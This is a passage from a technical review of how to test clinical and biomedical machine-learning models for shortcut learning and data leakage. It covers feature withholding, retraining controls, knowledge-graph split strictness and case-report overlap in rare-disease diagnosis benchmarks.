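TPR₁ and TPR₂ are the shares of diseased people whom the model detects on each device. If, for example, these were 90% and 50%, the overall detection rate would be 90% at φ = 1, 70% at φ = 0 and 50% at φ = −1. The actual test set had only 16 people in each of its four groups, so the estimates are rough. The two devices were also different versions of the same model, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

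Both studies use images, where researchers can set the correlation by choosing scans from a large pool or adding a noise pattern to any scan. Recordings of brain activity allow an even cleaner test. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) used electroencephalograms, which measure voltages on the scalp relative to a chosen reference point. Researchers can recompute a recording for a different reference, which changes only the processing and not the patient's diagnosis. *PhysioTRACE* trained one classifier on data in which a particular reference usually accompanied abnormal recordings, and a control on data without this link. Changing the reference altered the first classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control.

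Researchers can't recompute a patient's record as if a doctor had prescribed something else. To reverse the correlation between C and D in the invented example, they would have to rely on the 100 patients who take the drug but don't have the disease and the 100 who have the disease but don't take the drug. The test set would include only about 210 of the 10,000 patients, and all but ten of them would be unusual in some way that may matter medically.

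### Training a model on the shortcut alone

Researchers can also train a model that sees nothing except the suspected shortcut and compare its score with chance and with the full model. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of British employment tribunals, shows how this differs from hiding an input. The researchers trained one model on just 200 phrases that gave away the outcome, which tests whether the phrases are enough for a prediction. They separately deleted the phrases from the test cases, which tests whether a model trained on the full text relies on them. (Their third experiment retrained the model without the phrases.)

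In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) predicted heart attacks in patients who came to Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. They worried that their networks might detect which machine had recorded each electrocardiogram, as some X-ray models detect the hospital. So they trained a random forest to predict heart attacks from only the machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, while their best network reached 0.85. This gives some reassurance that the network wasn't relying on those machine details.

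They also tested whether age and sex were shortcuts. Training the networks to predict age from other patients' electrocardiograms before training them on heart attacks had raised the AUROC of one network from 0.793 to 0.852. To check whether this network had merely learned to infer the patient's age, which the hospital already knows, the researchers gave age and sex to a logistic regression together with the network's predictions. The regression's AUROC was 0.814 without the extra training and 0.850 with it. They conclude that age and sex were not shortcuts. However, the gain from the extra training shrank from 0.059 to 0.036, so better inference of age or sex may explain part of it.

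In *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset*, Williams examined a benchmark for predicting later cognitive impairment from brain waves, eye movements and breathing during sleep. A rule that ignored these signals and gave later recordings a higher risk reached an AUROC of 0.751 on the hidden validation data, compared with 0.752 for the best official entry.

The cause was a rule that patients needed at least 2,192 days (six years) of follow-up without impairment to be labeled negative, so the negative recordings had to be older. When Williams removed the timing differences this rule created, the AUROC of the date fell from 0.690 to 0.527.

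This does not prove that the best entry used the date. *Auditing Failure Attribution* points out that a successful model of this kind shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it. Williams's own networks, which analysed the raw signals, scored 0.683 to 0.701 across hospitals but only 0.501 to 0.556 on the hidden data. The date remained much more predictive there, so these networks had probably not learned to infer it reliably. They may have learned some other feature of the dataset.

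*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that a model's failure on partial input can also be misleading, because some simple patterns are visible only in the full input. In the task it studies, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. For some pairs, a model that saw only the second sentence gave the wrong answer, but adding a single noun from the first sentence corrected it.

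The same could happen with hospital equipment. Suppose one hospital uses cart 1 for suspected heart attacks and cart 2 for everyone else, while another hospital does the reverse. Neither the cart number nor the hospital predicts anything alone, but together they reveal whether the doctor suspected a heart attack. Nyström and colleagues included both location and cart number, so their random forest could have found such a pattern, but not a shortcut that was missing from the metadata, such as noise in the signal.

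### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Some attributes are impossible to delete. A chest X-ray shows signs of the patient's age throughout the image, and age is also a legitimate risk factor for many diseases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues at Google and University College London developed a test for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They varied how strongly a model encoded an attribute and checked whether the model's fairness changed.

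They gave each network a second task, predicting age, and adjusted how much this task influenced training. A positive influence made the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one made it discard information about age. They trained the model five times at each of 25 settings, producing 125 versions. For each version, they measured how accurately the patient's age could be predicted from its representation and how much its error rates varied with age. If error rates vary more with age in versions that encode age more strongly, the model is using age as a shortcut.

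For pleural effusion, the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.22, a weak sign of a shortcut. The correlation is negative because a smaller error means the model encodes age more strongly. When the researchers dropped patients from the training data until those with an effusion were 11.2 years older on average, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer significant. They also found a shortcut based on race in a model that detects enlarged hearts.

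How strongly a model encoded age was, on its own, a poor guide to how much its error rates varied with age. Among models that predicted age about equally well, with a mean error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data. A skin model encoded age strongly and detected acne unequally well across ages, but the correlation between the two was only −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other explanations for the unequal performance, such as acne looking different in older patients. A weak shortcut remains possible, though, because the p-value is close to the usual limit of 0.05.

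The method requires training many versions of a model, and it needs enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably. It detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) avoids the retraining by examining which parts of an image influence a trained model, but its evidence is correlational.

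## Withholding correlated entities from training

Researchers withhold an input before training and fit the model again to find out what it could have learned without that input. Hiding the input only from test patients does not show this. Researchers can use the same approach to test whether a model can handle two conditions that never appeared together in its training data, or whether it can suggest a drug for a disease that has no known treatment.

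### The procedure

A complete test has seven steps. In the invented example, the target is disease D and the strongly correlated input is drug C.

1. Choose the target, such as a first diagnosis of D. This determines which entries count as correlated. A test for depression might withhold codes for anxiety, while a test for heart failure might withhold codes for cardiomyopathy.
2. Measure how strongly each entity is associated with the target, using only the training patients. If the test patients contribute, the choice of what to withhold already depends on their outcomes. The time window also matters. A window of one visit mostly picks up orders that doctors place together, while a window of several years also picks up slow complications.
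3. Set a threshold and withhold what exceeds it. A lower threshold removes more shortcuts but also more medical evidence.
4. Decide what to withhold: the entity itself, the records that contain a particular pair, or the labels and links that connect the entity to others. Near-duplicates have to go too, such as a second code for the same drug.
5. Retrain the model from the beginning and tune it as carefully as the original. If it starts from ready-made code vectors, those vectors may still encode the correlation.
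6. Test the model on cases that need the withheld knowledge, since an average over all patients can hide its failures on them.
7. Repeat the removal and retraining with randomly chosen material of equal size, preferably several times. Most models do worse with less data, and this control shows how much of the loss has that cause.

The measure of association affects which entities exceed the threshold. The table compares C and the finding M with two other invented entities. One is a test that only five patients had, all of them with D. The other is a blood pressure reading that appears in 95% of records, whether or not the patient has D. Phi is the correlation coefficient that the study of imaging devices used.

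| Entity | Share of its patients who have D | Share of D patients who have it | PMI with D | Phi with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug C | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.89 |
| Finding M | 44% | 70% | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| Rare test | 100% | 0.5% | 2.30 | 0.07 |
| Blood pressure reading | 10% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

PMI ranks the rare test first, although withholding it would change only five records. Ranking entities by the share of D patients who have them puts the blood pressure reading first, although having a reading is unrelated to having D. Phi ranks C first because phi is high only when two entities mostly appear in the same patients. At a phi threshold of 0.5, researchers would withhold only C, but at 0.4 they would also withhold M and leave the model with nothing useful.

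Mullenbach, Swartz and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Base Completion for Constructing Problem-Oriented Medical Records*, used another measure to rank the drugs, procedures and laboratory tests that might belong to a medical problem:

importance = ln P(entity | problem) − ln P(entity | no problem)

They wanted a short list of candidates for doctors to label, but the same score could help choose what to withhold. The score is 4.39 for C and 1.95 for M. It is infinite for the rare test because no patient without D had that test, so a score like this needs a minimum number of patients.

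### What each kind of withholding asks

Researchers can withhold different things in step 4, and the choice changes the question.

| What researchers withhold | What stays in the training data | Question |
|---|---|---|
| An entity as an input, in every record | All the patients and their outcomes | Can the other inputs carry the prediction? |
| All records that contain a given pair | Records with only one of the two | Can the model handle a new combination? |
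| An entity's labels or links | The entity and other facts about it | Can the model reach an entity it was never taught? |

In the invented example, a model can still predict partly from M when researchers withhold C as an input. Real records usually contain more substitutes. Luo and colleagues argue that a model can largely reconstruct diagnoses from procedures. Researchers who withhold a diagnosis may therefore have to withhold the related procedures too.

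Removing records requires more care, because it changes which patients remain. Suppose researchers remove every record that contains both C and D. They lose 900 of the 1,000 patients with D but keep the 100 patients who take C and don't have D. No remaining patient who takes C has D, so the model learns that C rules D out. The table shows the results of testing each model on new patients like the original 10,000, assuming the model makes the best possible use of its training data.

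| Training data | Patients with D | Share of patients on C who have D | AUROC on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 records | 1,000 | 90% | 0.98 |
| Without the 900 records that contain both C and D | 100 | 0% | 0.09 |
| Without 900 random records | About 910 | 90% | 0.98 |
| Without 900 random records of patients with D | 100 | 47% | 0.98 |

Removing 900 random records is too weak a control, because it removes only about 90 patients with D. Removing 900 random patients with D matches both the number of records and the number of cases lost. A model trained without those patients still reaches 0.98, so the shortage of cases does not explain the fall to 0.09.

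The removal itself created a false rule, however, so the result doesn't show that the model is bad at new combinations. This problem is less likely if neither member of the pair is the target. For example, researchers could withhold everyone who has both diabetes and kidney disease from training, then test how well the model predicts death in such patients.

### Withholding inputs

Few studies apply this whole procedure to structured patient records. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) shows why more would be useful. Codes for major depression often follow codes for anxiety or personality disorders, and codes for heart failure often follow codes for hypertensive heart disease or cardiomyopathy. A model may predict the later code from the earlier one, so a good score on a single code can overstate what the model has learned. The paper names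 this as a limitation and recommends evaluating related codes together.

One of the closest studies that withhold inputs comes from Alzheimer's research. In *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 2,649 people in three research cohorts, mainly to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and predict its progression. As a side task, the model had to identify nine other conditions, such as diabetes and depression, in 1,739 people whose medical histories were available.

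The researchers derived the labels for these conditions from the medical histories. They then withheld the histories, all drugs, and the laboratory values that define a condition, such as blood glucose for diabetes. The model still had demographic data, family history, brain volumes and other biological measurements.

The mean AUROC over the nine conditions was 0.565. Coronary artery disease had the highest score, at 0.634, while diabetes (0.512) and high blood lipids (0.519) were close to chance. Most of the remaining signal came from demographics. In a separate cohort of 980 people, the mean over eight of the conditions was also 0.565.

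The remaining inputs therefore carried little information about the other conditions. But the researchers never trained a version with the withheld inputs restored, so the study did not measure whether withholding them lowered performance. The task also had a small weight in training, and a model built only to recognise diabetes might have done better. Chance also affected the results. The score for diabetes averaged 0.551 over three training runs with different random seeds.

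The same researchers also withheld tests of memory and thinking from the main task, diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, because doctors base the diagnosis partly on those tests. How well the model did without them depended on what else each cohort had measured. Its AUROC was 0.947 in the largest cohort, which had brain volumes and other biomarkers, but 0.424, no better than chance, in a cohort of 69 people with little besides demographics and brain scans.

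The choice of test cases also matters. Retraining the model without brain scans lowered the AUROC for diagnosis only from 0.936 to 0.935. However, just 219 of the 2,649 participants had scans in the data, so the overall AUROC could barely have changed even if the scans were important for those people.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* reports scores for both kinds of removal. Hiding 200 revealing phrases from the test cases lowered macro-F1 (an average over the possible outcomes) from 62.27 to 60.85, while retraining without the phrases gave 61.62. Retraining recovered about half of the small loss, which suggests that the original model had underused the other evidence in the text.

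### Withholding combinations

Singh, Ujjain and colleagues (2025), in *CrossMed*, tested models on new combinations of scan type, body part and task. They labelled 20,200 multiple-choice questions about medical images by these three attributes. A classification question might ask whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, while a segmentation question asks which of four outlines correctly marks a tumour or other abnormality.

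The researchers withheld one combination at a time and tested two language models that can process images. They called a training example *related* if it shared two of the three elements with the withheld combination, and *unrelated* if it shared at most one. They also tried training examples that shared no elements with the test questions.

| Training examples | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
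| All combinations, including the tested one | 84.3% |
| Related | 83.2% |
| Unrelated | 48.7% |
| No element in common | 58.1% |

Related examples were almost as useful as examples of the tested combination itself. Accuracy was still 60% to 63% when the models trained on only a tenth of the related examples, so the amount of data does not explain their advantage.

In the last row of the table, models trained on examples with nothing in common scored 58.1%, higher than the 48.7% for models trained on unrelated examples. This is odd because, if shared elements help, the models in the last row should do worst. Singh and colleagues treat the 58.1% as a sign of robust generalisation and do not explain the difference. The two figures may come from different sets of test questions.

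The benchmark has only five combinations: classification and segmentation of chest X-rays, the same two tasks for brain MRI, and classification of lung CT scans. For X-rays and MRI, the only related examples therefore show the same type of scan and body part, with a different task. The 83.2% result shows that a model can perform a new task on familiar images, but not that a model trained on brain MRI and chest X-rays could interpret a chest MRI.

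The paper reports an accuracy of 72.0% for lung CT scans with related training, but none of the other four combinations shares two elements with lung CT scans, so it is unclear what the model trained on. Patient records would also pose a different problem, since a new combination there might be two diseases that affect each other's symptoms.

### Withholding what doctors taught the model

When researchers withhold labels, the entity stays in the data but the model receives no correct answers about it. Mullenbach and colleagues tested this while developing a way to organise records by medical problem, so that a doctor could see together every drug, procedure and test relevant to, say, an irregular heartbeat. Physicians labelled the relevant items for 32 problems. The researchers trained a model on 22 of the problems, tuned it on five, and used the labels for the last five only for testing.

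The model represents the problem, the item and the type of relation (drug, procedure or test) by vectors s, t and r, and multiplies them number by number:

score = Σ_k s_k r_k t_k

Training raises the scores of relevant items above those of irrelevant ones. The *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) measures the result by averaging 1/position over the correct items, where position is an item's place in the model's ranking. The MRR would be 1 if every correct item came first and 0.5 if every one came second.

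| Version of the model | MRR on the five withheld problems |
|---|---|
| Ready-made code vectors, without further training | 0.302 |
| The same vectors, trained on the 22 labelled problems | 0.392 |
| The same, with added co-occurrence features | 0.590 |

Training on the labelled problems improved the ranking for problems without labels, so some of what the model learned was general. But the code vectors came from the insurance claims of 4 million people and already reflected which drugs and tests accompany the withheld problems.

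The largest gain came from features that count how often a problem and an item appear together in the records of 10,000 patients. Most of this gain came from orders on which a doctor had listed the diagnosis the order was for, which is almost the answer itself. Using these orders is fine for a tool that organises records, because the hospital will have them when it uses the tool. But it means the test did not remove co-occurrence from the model's evidence.

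The average share of relevant drugs that the model ranked in its top five fell from 53% to 49% after training on the labels, then rose to 63% with the added features. These averages hide some failures. The best version found 84% of the relevant drugs for urinary tract infection but none for sleep apnoea, which few drugs treat directly. With only five test problems, one such case can shift the average considerably.

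Mullenbach and colleagues also tried withholding random labels instead of whole problems. The trained model then reached an MRR of 0.826, compared with 0.392 when whole problems were withheld, but each correct item in the random-label test was ranked against fewer wrong ones. The difference therefore overstates how much performance drops when a problem has no labels.

*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) has a similar gap in its training labels, although nobody chose the missing diagnoses for their correlations. One of its datasets was a sample of 10,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, and many diagnoses in the test set never appeared in the training set. Seven existing models trained on patient records scored 1.41 to 7.99 points lower on this sample than on the older MIMIC-III data. The scores are weighted F1, which accounts for both missed diagnoses and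 false alarms and gives common diagnoses more weight.

The paper's own model, which adds information about the meaning of the codes, lost only 0.96 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, had the highest weighted F1 on both datasets. These results fit the idea that knowing what a diagnosis means helps when the training data contain no examples of it. But the datasets also differ in their patients and coding, so a fairer test would compare two training samples from MIMIC-IV, one that includes the missing diagnoses and one that excludes them.

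### Withholding a whole area of medicine

Researchers in drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, have developed stricter tests. Their data are usually a *knowledge graph*, a network whose nodes are drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms and whose links are recorded facts, such as that a drug treats a disease. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) presents TxGNN, a neural network that predicts missing links in a graph of 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no listed drug treatment.

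Huang and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with SSRIs, a class of antidepressants. If the training data link an SSRI to major depression and the model is tested on obsessive-compulsive disorder, it can suggest the same drug because the two disorders are closely related. The suggestion is correct, and a doctor might reason the same way. But this approach fails when neither a disease nor its close relatives have known drugs, and finding drugs for such diseases is a main reason for building the model.

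They therefore tested TxGNN and eight other methods with increasingly strict kinds of withholding. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve.

| What the researchers withheld | What the model could still use | Result for predicting treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Random drug–disease pairs | Other drugs for the same disease | TxGNN 0.913, best other method 0.873 |
| All drugs for randomly chosen diseases | Drugs for related diseases | TxGNN 19.0% above the next best |
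| All drugs for a whole disease area, and some other links | Genes, symptoms and drugs from other areas | TxGNN 0.5% to 59.3% above the next best |

The nine disease areas included mental health, cancer and cardiovascular disease. TxGNN's average advantage across them was 25.7%, although the paper's abstract gives 49.2%.

TxGNN compensates for missing drugs by borrowing from similar diseases. It measures the similarity of diseases i and j, written sim(i, j), by counting the genes, symptoms, exposures and other diseases to which both have links. It then averages the vectors h_j of the most similar diseases:

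h_sim = Σ_j [ sim(i, j) / Σ_k sim(i, k) ] h_j

A separate step sets how much of this average to mix into the disease's own vector. The model still relies on similarity between diseases, but when a whole disease area is withheld, it has to find useful similar diseases in other areas through shared biology instead of copying a drug from the nearest treated disease.

The percentages compare TxGNN with other methods, so they do not show how much accuracy TxGNN lost under stricter withholding. Withholding a disease area also leaves a sparser graph. To separate the effect of losing related diseases with known treatments from the effect of losing data, researchers could remove the same numbers of drug links and other links at random. Withholding randomly chosen diseases is only a partial control, because it does not thin the rest of the graph in the same way.

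Huang and colleagues also compared TxGNN's new suggestions with the hospital records of 1.27 million adults. For each drug and disease, they calculated how much higher the odds of receiving the drug were for that disease than for other diseases. The mean logarithm of this ratio was 2.26 for TxGNN's top suggestions, compared with 1.09 on average and 2.92 for approved treatments. Doctors may already be prescribing some of the suggested drugs off-label. But this check itself relies on co-occurrence, and a drug can be common among patients with one disease because it treats another disease they often have.

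*Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet* (Hu, Oleshko and colleagues, 2026) repeated the disease-area test with a model that evaluates the chains of links between a disease and a drug. The model's mean reciprocal rank was 0.83 for adrenal gland diseases, 0.61 for cell proliferation, 0.46 for anaemia, 0.36 for mental health and 0.23 for cardiovascular diseases. Random guessing would give about 0.0001. Two general graph networks tested for comparison scored close to random on some measures.

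Predictions were slightly more accurate for nodes with more links (correlation 0.23), so the model still tended to favour the drugs and diseases that scientists have studied most.

Hu and colleagues also ran something close to a random-removal control. They deleted random links from the background graph, which contains everything except the drug–disease links used for training. This harmed drug predictions only when it removed 50% to 80% of the links. In a separate test, deleting the 5% of nodes with the most links caused a substantial drop in prediction performance.

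This suggests that the model depends heavily on a few hubs, but the two deletions did not remove the same number of links. Deleting the best-connected 5% of nodes removes more than 5% of the links. A matched control would delete the same number of links at random.

### Withheld links that return by another route

Withholding a link from training achieves little if the same information remains elsewhere in the graph. For example, a model can answer a test question about a drug correctly if the training data contain the same fact under another label. *VitaGraph* (2025) describes this problem in DRKG, a graph for drug repurposing. A standard model reached an AUROC of 0.914 on DRKG, but the researchers found that leakage between the training and test data had significantly affected the results. They looked for duplicate links, relations that repeat one another under different names, and redundant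 entities.

Indirect links are harder to deal with. *ReactEmbed* (2025), a study of proteins and small molecules, compared three levels of strictness in removing links. When the researchers left all the links in place, performance was artificially high. When they removed every link involving an entity very similar to one in the test set, the model still predicted well. The strictest version also removed any node that connected a test pair in two steps, which prevented indirect leakage but left a very sparse graph.

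In a clinical graph, the strictest version of this test would remove from training every gene or symptom connected to both the drug and the disease whose link is being tested. Some of those connections might accidentally reveal the answer, but others might be the biological reason the drug works. Without the biological connections, a model may have no legitimate way to infer the link.

Strict withholding also affects some models more than others. *Towards a more inductive world for drug repurposing approaches* (2023) compared models that predict which proteins a drug acts on. Some were *transductive*, meaning they build their representations from a graph that already includes the test drugs and proteins. Others were *inductive*, meaning they can process new drugs and proteins. The transductive models' AUROC fell more under stricter data splits than usual, while the inductive models performed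 about as well as before.

Strict withholding is not always possible with the available data. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) used a random split to predict which diseases a drug treats, because its source database lacks the dates for these links needed to train on older discoveries and test on newer ones. The paper acknowledges that the random split risks leakage and inflated scores, and it leaves tests on diseases absent from the training data to future work.

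## Rare diseases and incomplete records

Models that suggest drugs for untreated diseases have to make predictions where the training data contain no answers. Clinical prediction models face a similar difficulty when a patient has a rare disease or an incomplete record. These cases involve at least four different problems, which researchers often treat as one, and a removal test usually simulates only one of them.

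### Four different problems

A *rare entity* is a code that appears only a few times in the training data, so a model has little to learn from. A *rare combination* is a pair of common entities that seldom occur together. A common disease can also appear without its usual signs, and a record can have missing entries, for instance because another hospital wrote the prescription.

| Problem | In the invented example | Closest removal test | Weakness of the test |
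|---|---|---|---|
| Rare entity | The test that only five patients had | Withhold the entity, or its labels and links, from training | It leaves no examples instead of a few |
| Rare combination | The 100 patients who take drug C but don't have disease D | Withhold all records with the pair from training | The model may learn that the two never occur together |
| Common disease without its usual signs | The 30 patients with D who have neither C nor finding M | Score only patients who lack the signs | There are few such patients, and they may be unusual in other ways |
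| Missing entries | A patient who takes C but whose record does not list it | Hide C in the test patients' records | The entry is missing for a reason unrelated to the patient |

Hiding C tests how a model handles missing entries. It does not test how the model handles unusual forms of the disease, because hiding C does not change whether the patient was treated. A rare disease also does not always involve rare entities, since its symptoms may all be common and only their combination unusual.

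### When the knowledge base describes the test patient

Many programs for diagnosing rare diseases compare a patient's findings with a profile of each disease and rank the diseases by how well they match. These programs do not learn from patient records. The findings are described with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of about 18,000 abnormalities. A companion database lists the findings reported for each disease and the publications that support each entry.

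Researchers often test these programs on patients from published case reports. If curators used the same report to write the disease's profile, the program can match the patient against a description of that same patient. This is a form of leakage, even though the patient's record contains nothing improper.

In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in Phenopacket Store, a collection of more than 10,000 structured patient records. In 74.6% of cases, the profile of the correct disease cited the patient's own case report at least once. On average, that report was the only source for a third of the profile, and in 19.6% of cases it was the only source for all of it.

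For each test patient, the researchers removed the entries whose only source was that patient's report. They then reran the unchanged programs on 2,227 patients and measured *Recall@1*, the share of patients for whom a program ranked the correct disease first.

| Program | Recall@1 with all entries | Recall@1 after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomizer | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| LIRICAL | 48.7% | 17.2% |
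| Simple similarity score | 64.8% | 25.9% |

For 510 patients, the removal left no entries for the correct disease, so Phenomizer could not find it. These patients account for about half of Phenomizer's drop. Among the other 1,717 patients, its Recall@1 fell from 37.2% to 15.8%.

Deleting any part of a profile might make a disease harder to find, so as a control the researchers deleted the same number of entries from other sources. They chose entries of similar rarity and specificity, mostly from the same branch of the vocabulary, and could do this for 597 patients. Recall@1 fell from 42.4% to 19.4% without the entries from the patient's report, but was about 43% without the matched entries.

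The leakage works because entries from a patient's own report fit that patient well, but the control entries did not have to fit equally well. Deleting equally well-fitting entries from an independent source might have hurt Phenomizer's performance just as much. The experiment therefore shows that Phenomizer relied on the report, but not that the report's entries were medically wrong or useless for other patients.

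Each entry also cites a publication, not a particular patient, and some publications describe many patients. The effect was smaller but still large among 135 patients who were each the only one from their publication in the collection. Their Recall@1 fell from 55.6% to 34.8%.

Removing the overlap also changes how the programs compare with language models. On the same patients, eight open language models averaged a Recall@1 of 10.7%, far below Phenomizer's original 44.8% but close to its 12.2% after the removal. The best of the eight scored higher, at 17.9%. But the researchers could not remove the case reports from the language models' training data, so the models' scores may still be too high.

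### Before and after a case report enters the database

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, used the growth of HPO as a natural experiment. They took patients whose case reports HPO first cited between 2021 and 2026 and compared the release just before the first citation with the release that added it, keeping the patients' findings the same. The main test covered 991 patients from 154 publications and used mean reciprocal rank.

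| HPO release | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Before HPO cited the report | 0.26 |
| After HPO cited the report | 0.84 |
| The later release, without any entry that cites the report | 0.05 |

General growth of the database does not explain the rise. The score changed by only 0.002 for publications from the same period that HPO did not start citing. Adding artificial findings to the profiles also did not reproduce the rise, even when the researchers matched these findings to the real additions in number, specificity and organ system.

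The score of 0.05 is lower than the original 0.26, although neither version of the database cites the report. One reason is that the removal deleted every entry that cited the report, even if other publications supported the same fact. Competing diseases had also gained entries by the time of the later release.

Ahmed and colleagues combine the scores to estimate how much the report contributed:

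effect = (0.84 − 0.26) − (0.05 − 0.26) = 0.79

The second bracket is meant to subtract changes that would have happened without the report. But the earlier release had no entries from the report to remove, so 0.26 appears in both brackets and cancels out. The effect is then the difference between 0.84 and 0.05, which includes the harm from deleting facts that had other support. The rise from 0.26 to 0.84 is a better estimate of what the report added, because it involves no deletion.

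Removing only the entries with no other source gave an effect of 0.37. This analysis used a somewhat smaller group of 868 patients, so the milder rule may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also selected patients because HPO had come to cite their reports, so the size of the effect does not apply to every benchmark.

### How much to remove

A strict rule deletes established medical facts, but a mild one may leave some leakage in place. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Glasgow group as the Phenomizer experiment, compared both rules on Phenopacket Store. The comparison used the group's own ranking program, which gives more weight to findings that occur in few diseases. An ultra-rare disease is defined here as one that affects fewer than ten people per million.

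| Entries removed | Recall@1, ultra-rare diseases | Recall@1, less rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 41.9% |
| Those with the patient's report as their only source | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| All those that the patient's report supports | 5.2% | 6.1% |

With all entries in place, the program seemed to do better on the rarest diseases. The advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the overlap.

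The 5.2% figure is too pessimistic, because a report about a patient with a known disease usually mentions many of the disease's established signs, and the strict rule deletes those signs no matter how many other papers describe them. The 25.6% figure may be too optimistic, because the same people often wrote both the patient records and the disease profiles. One curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records, and that curator also contributed about 21,800 entries to the disease profiles. The matching entries that remained under the mild rule had support from another publication, but for 91.2% of them, the collection also included patients with the same disease from that publication.

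Deleting entries by publication cannot remove this shared authorship. The researchers therefore ran the same program, unchanged, on three cohorts from Germany and Canada that other groups had described, with 243 ultra-rare cases across 63 diseases. Recall@1 was 23.0% (95% confidence interval 14.7% to 32.7%), which supports the upper part of the range. It was 19.4% for the 216 patients whose diseases do not appear in Phenopacket Store.

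They had excluded a fourth cohort because its patients came from case reports curated within the same network of databases as HPO. The program scored 52.0% on that cohort, close to its 49.4% on Phenopacket Store before any removal. The similar scores are consistent with shared sources having inflated both.

The program's accuracy varied widely across the outside cohorts. It ranked the correct disease first for 19.8% of 177 patients in one cohort, 53.8% of 39 in another and none of 27 in the third. The average of 23.0% is therefore a poor guide to how the program would perform at another hospital. The people who coded the outside patients' findings may also have consulted the disease profiles, which would leave some overlap between the two.

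The study also shows that a few well-known diseases can dominate an average. Eight small language models ranked the correct disease first in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases, while most reached 33% to 41% on the less rare ones. But neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disorder, accounted for about a third of the less rare cases. When the researchers gave every disease equal weight, the gap shrank from 9–25 times to about 2–6 times.

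They also tested whether their own program depended on a single characteristic sign. Deleting the most informative finding from each patient with an ultra-rare disease lowered Recall@1 by only 4.4 percentage points. When they kept only findings shared by more than 100 diseases, Recall@1 was still 16.8%. The program could evidently use combinations of fairly ordinary findings, although atypical patients may also differ in ways that deleting a sign does not reproduce.

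### Giving rare codes a description

KEEP used a medical ontology to make up for having few examples of rare codes. *EHRAdapt* (Goncalves, Liu and Ray, 2026) used written descriptions instead. It trained a small adapter that converts clinical codes into inputs for a general language model, whose parameters stay fixed. The training data came from about 4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an American health system. Of the 78,384 distinct codes, the most common appeared 87.6 million times and the median about 20 times.

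The vector for each code c has two parts:

e_c = P z_c + r_c

Here z_c is a vector that BioLORD, a language model trained on medical ontologies, produces from the code's description. P is a conversion shared by all codes, and r_c is a correction learned from the records for that code alone. Most of the training data for P comes from common codes, but a rare code with a similar description also benefits, even if it appears only once.

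Goncalves and colleagues divided the codes into ten groups by frequency and measured the model's loss when predicting the next code in a record. Without the descriptions, the loss increased most for rare codes. Without the individual corrections, the loss increased overall but decreased in the three rarest groups, presumably because a correction learned from one or two examples is mostly noise. The overall loss barely reflects these effects on rare codes, because the most common group accounted for 98.6% of the test predictions.

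Removing the descriptions also removes P, which leaves the model with fewer parameters and no structure shared between codes, so the comparison does not prove that the descriptions' meaning helped. As a control, the researchers shuffled the description vectors among codes of the same kind for one of their three language models, so that one diagnosis received the vector of another. The control model had the same vectors and number of parameters, but the wrong description for each code.

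Shuffling raised the loss by 2.41 in the rarest group, 3.57 in the next and 0.04 in the most common. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the correct code, so shuffling typically reduced that probability by a factor of about 11 in the rarest group and by only about 4% in the most common.

This is stronger evidence than a higher score after adding descriptions, which could come from extra parameters or from any set of well-spaced vectors that kept the model from overfitting. The shuffled model had both advantages, so the difference suggests that matching codes to their own descriptions matters. Unequal training is not an obvious alternative explanation, since the selected versions of the shuffled model had trained for longer on average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the comparison used three runs on one language model.

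Even this control does not show that the model learned something other than co-occurrence. Diseases with similar descriptions often occur in similar patients, so a correct description may help mainly by linking a rare code to common codes whose co-occurrences the model has already learned. Relying on these links can be medically sensible, but it may fail for a rare disease that differs from common diseases with similar descriptions.

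The researchers also used the vectors to recognise infectious diseases from the codes recorded in the two months before diagnosis. For six groups of rare infections, including hepatitis A and several tick-borne diseases, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.233 to 0.247, depending on the language model, compared with 0.190 for a random forest based on code counts. Removing the descriptions lowered the area by 0.036 to 0.051 for these infections and by 0.013 to 0.025 for seven diseases that were more frequent.

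Removing the individual corrections also made the rare infections harder to recognise, even though it improved prediction of the rarest codes. A likely reason is that patients with a rare infection have mostly common codes in their records before the diagnosis, and the corrections help with common codes. The researchers did not run the shuffled control on these disease tasks, so the improvement there could have other causes.

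### Codes that another hospital uses

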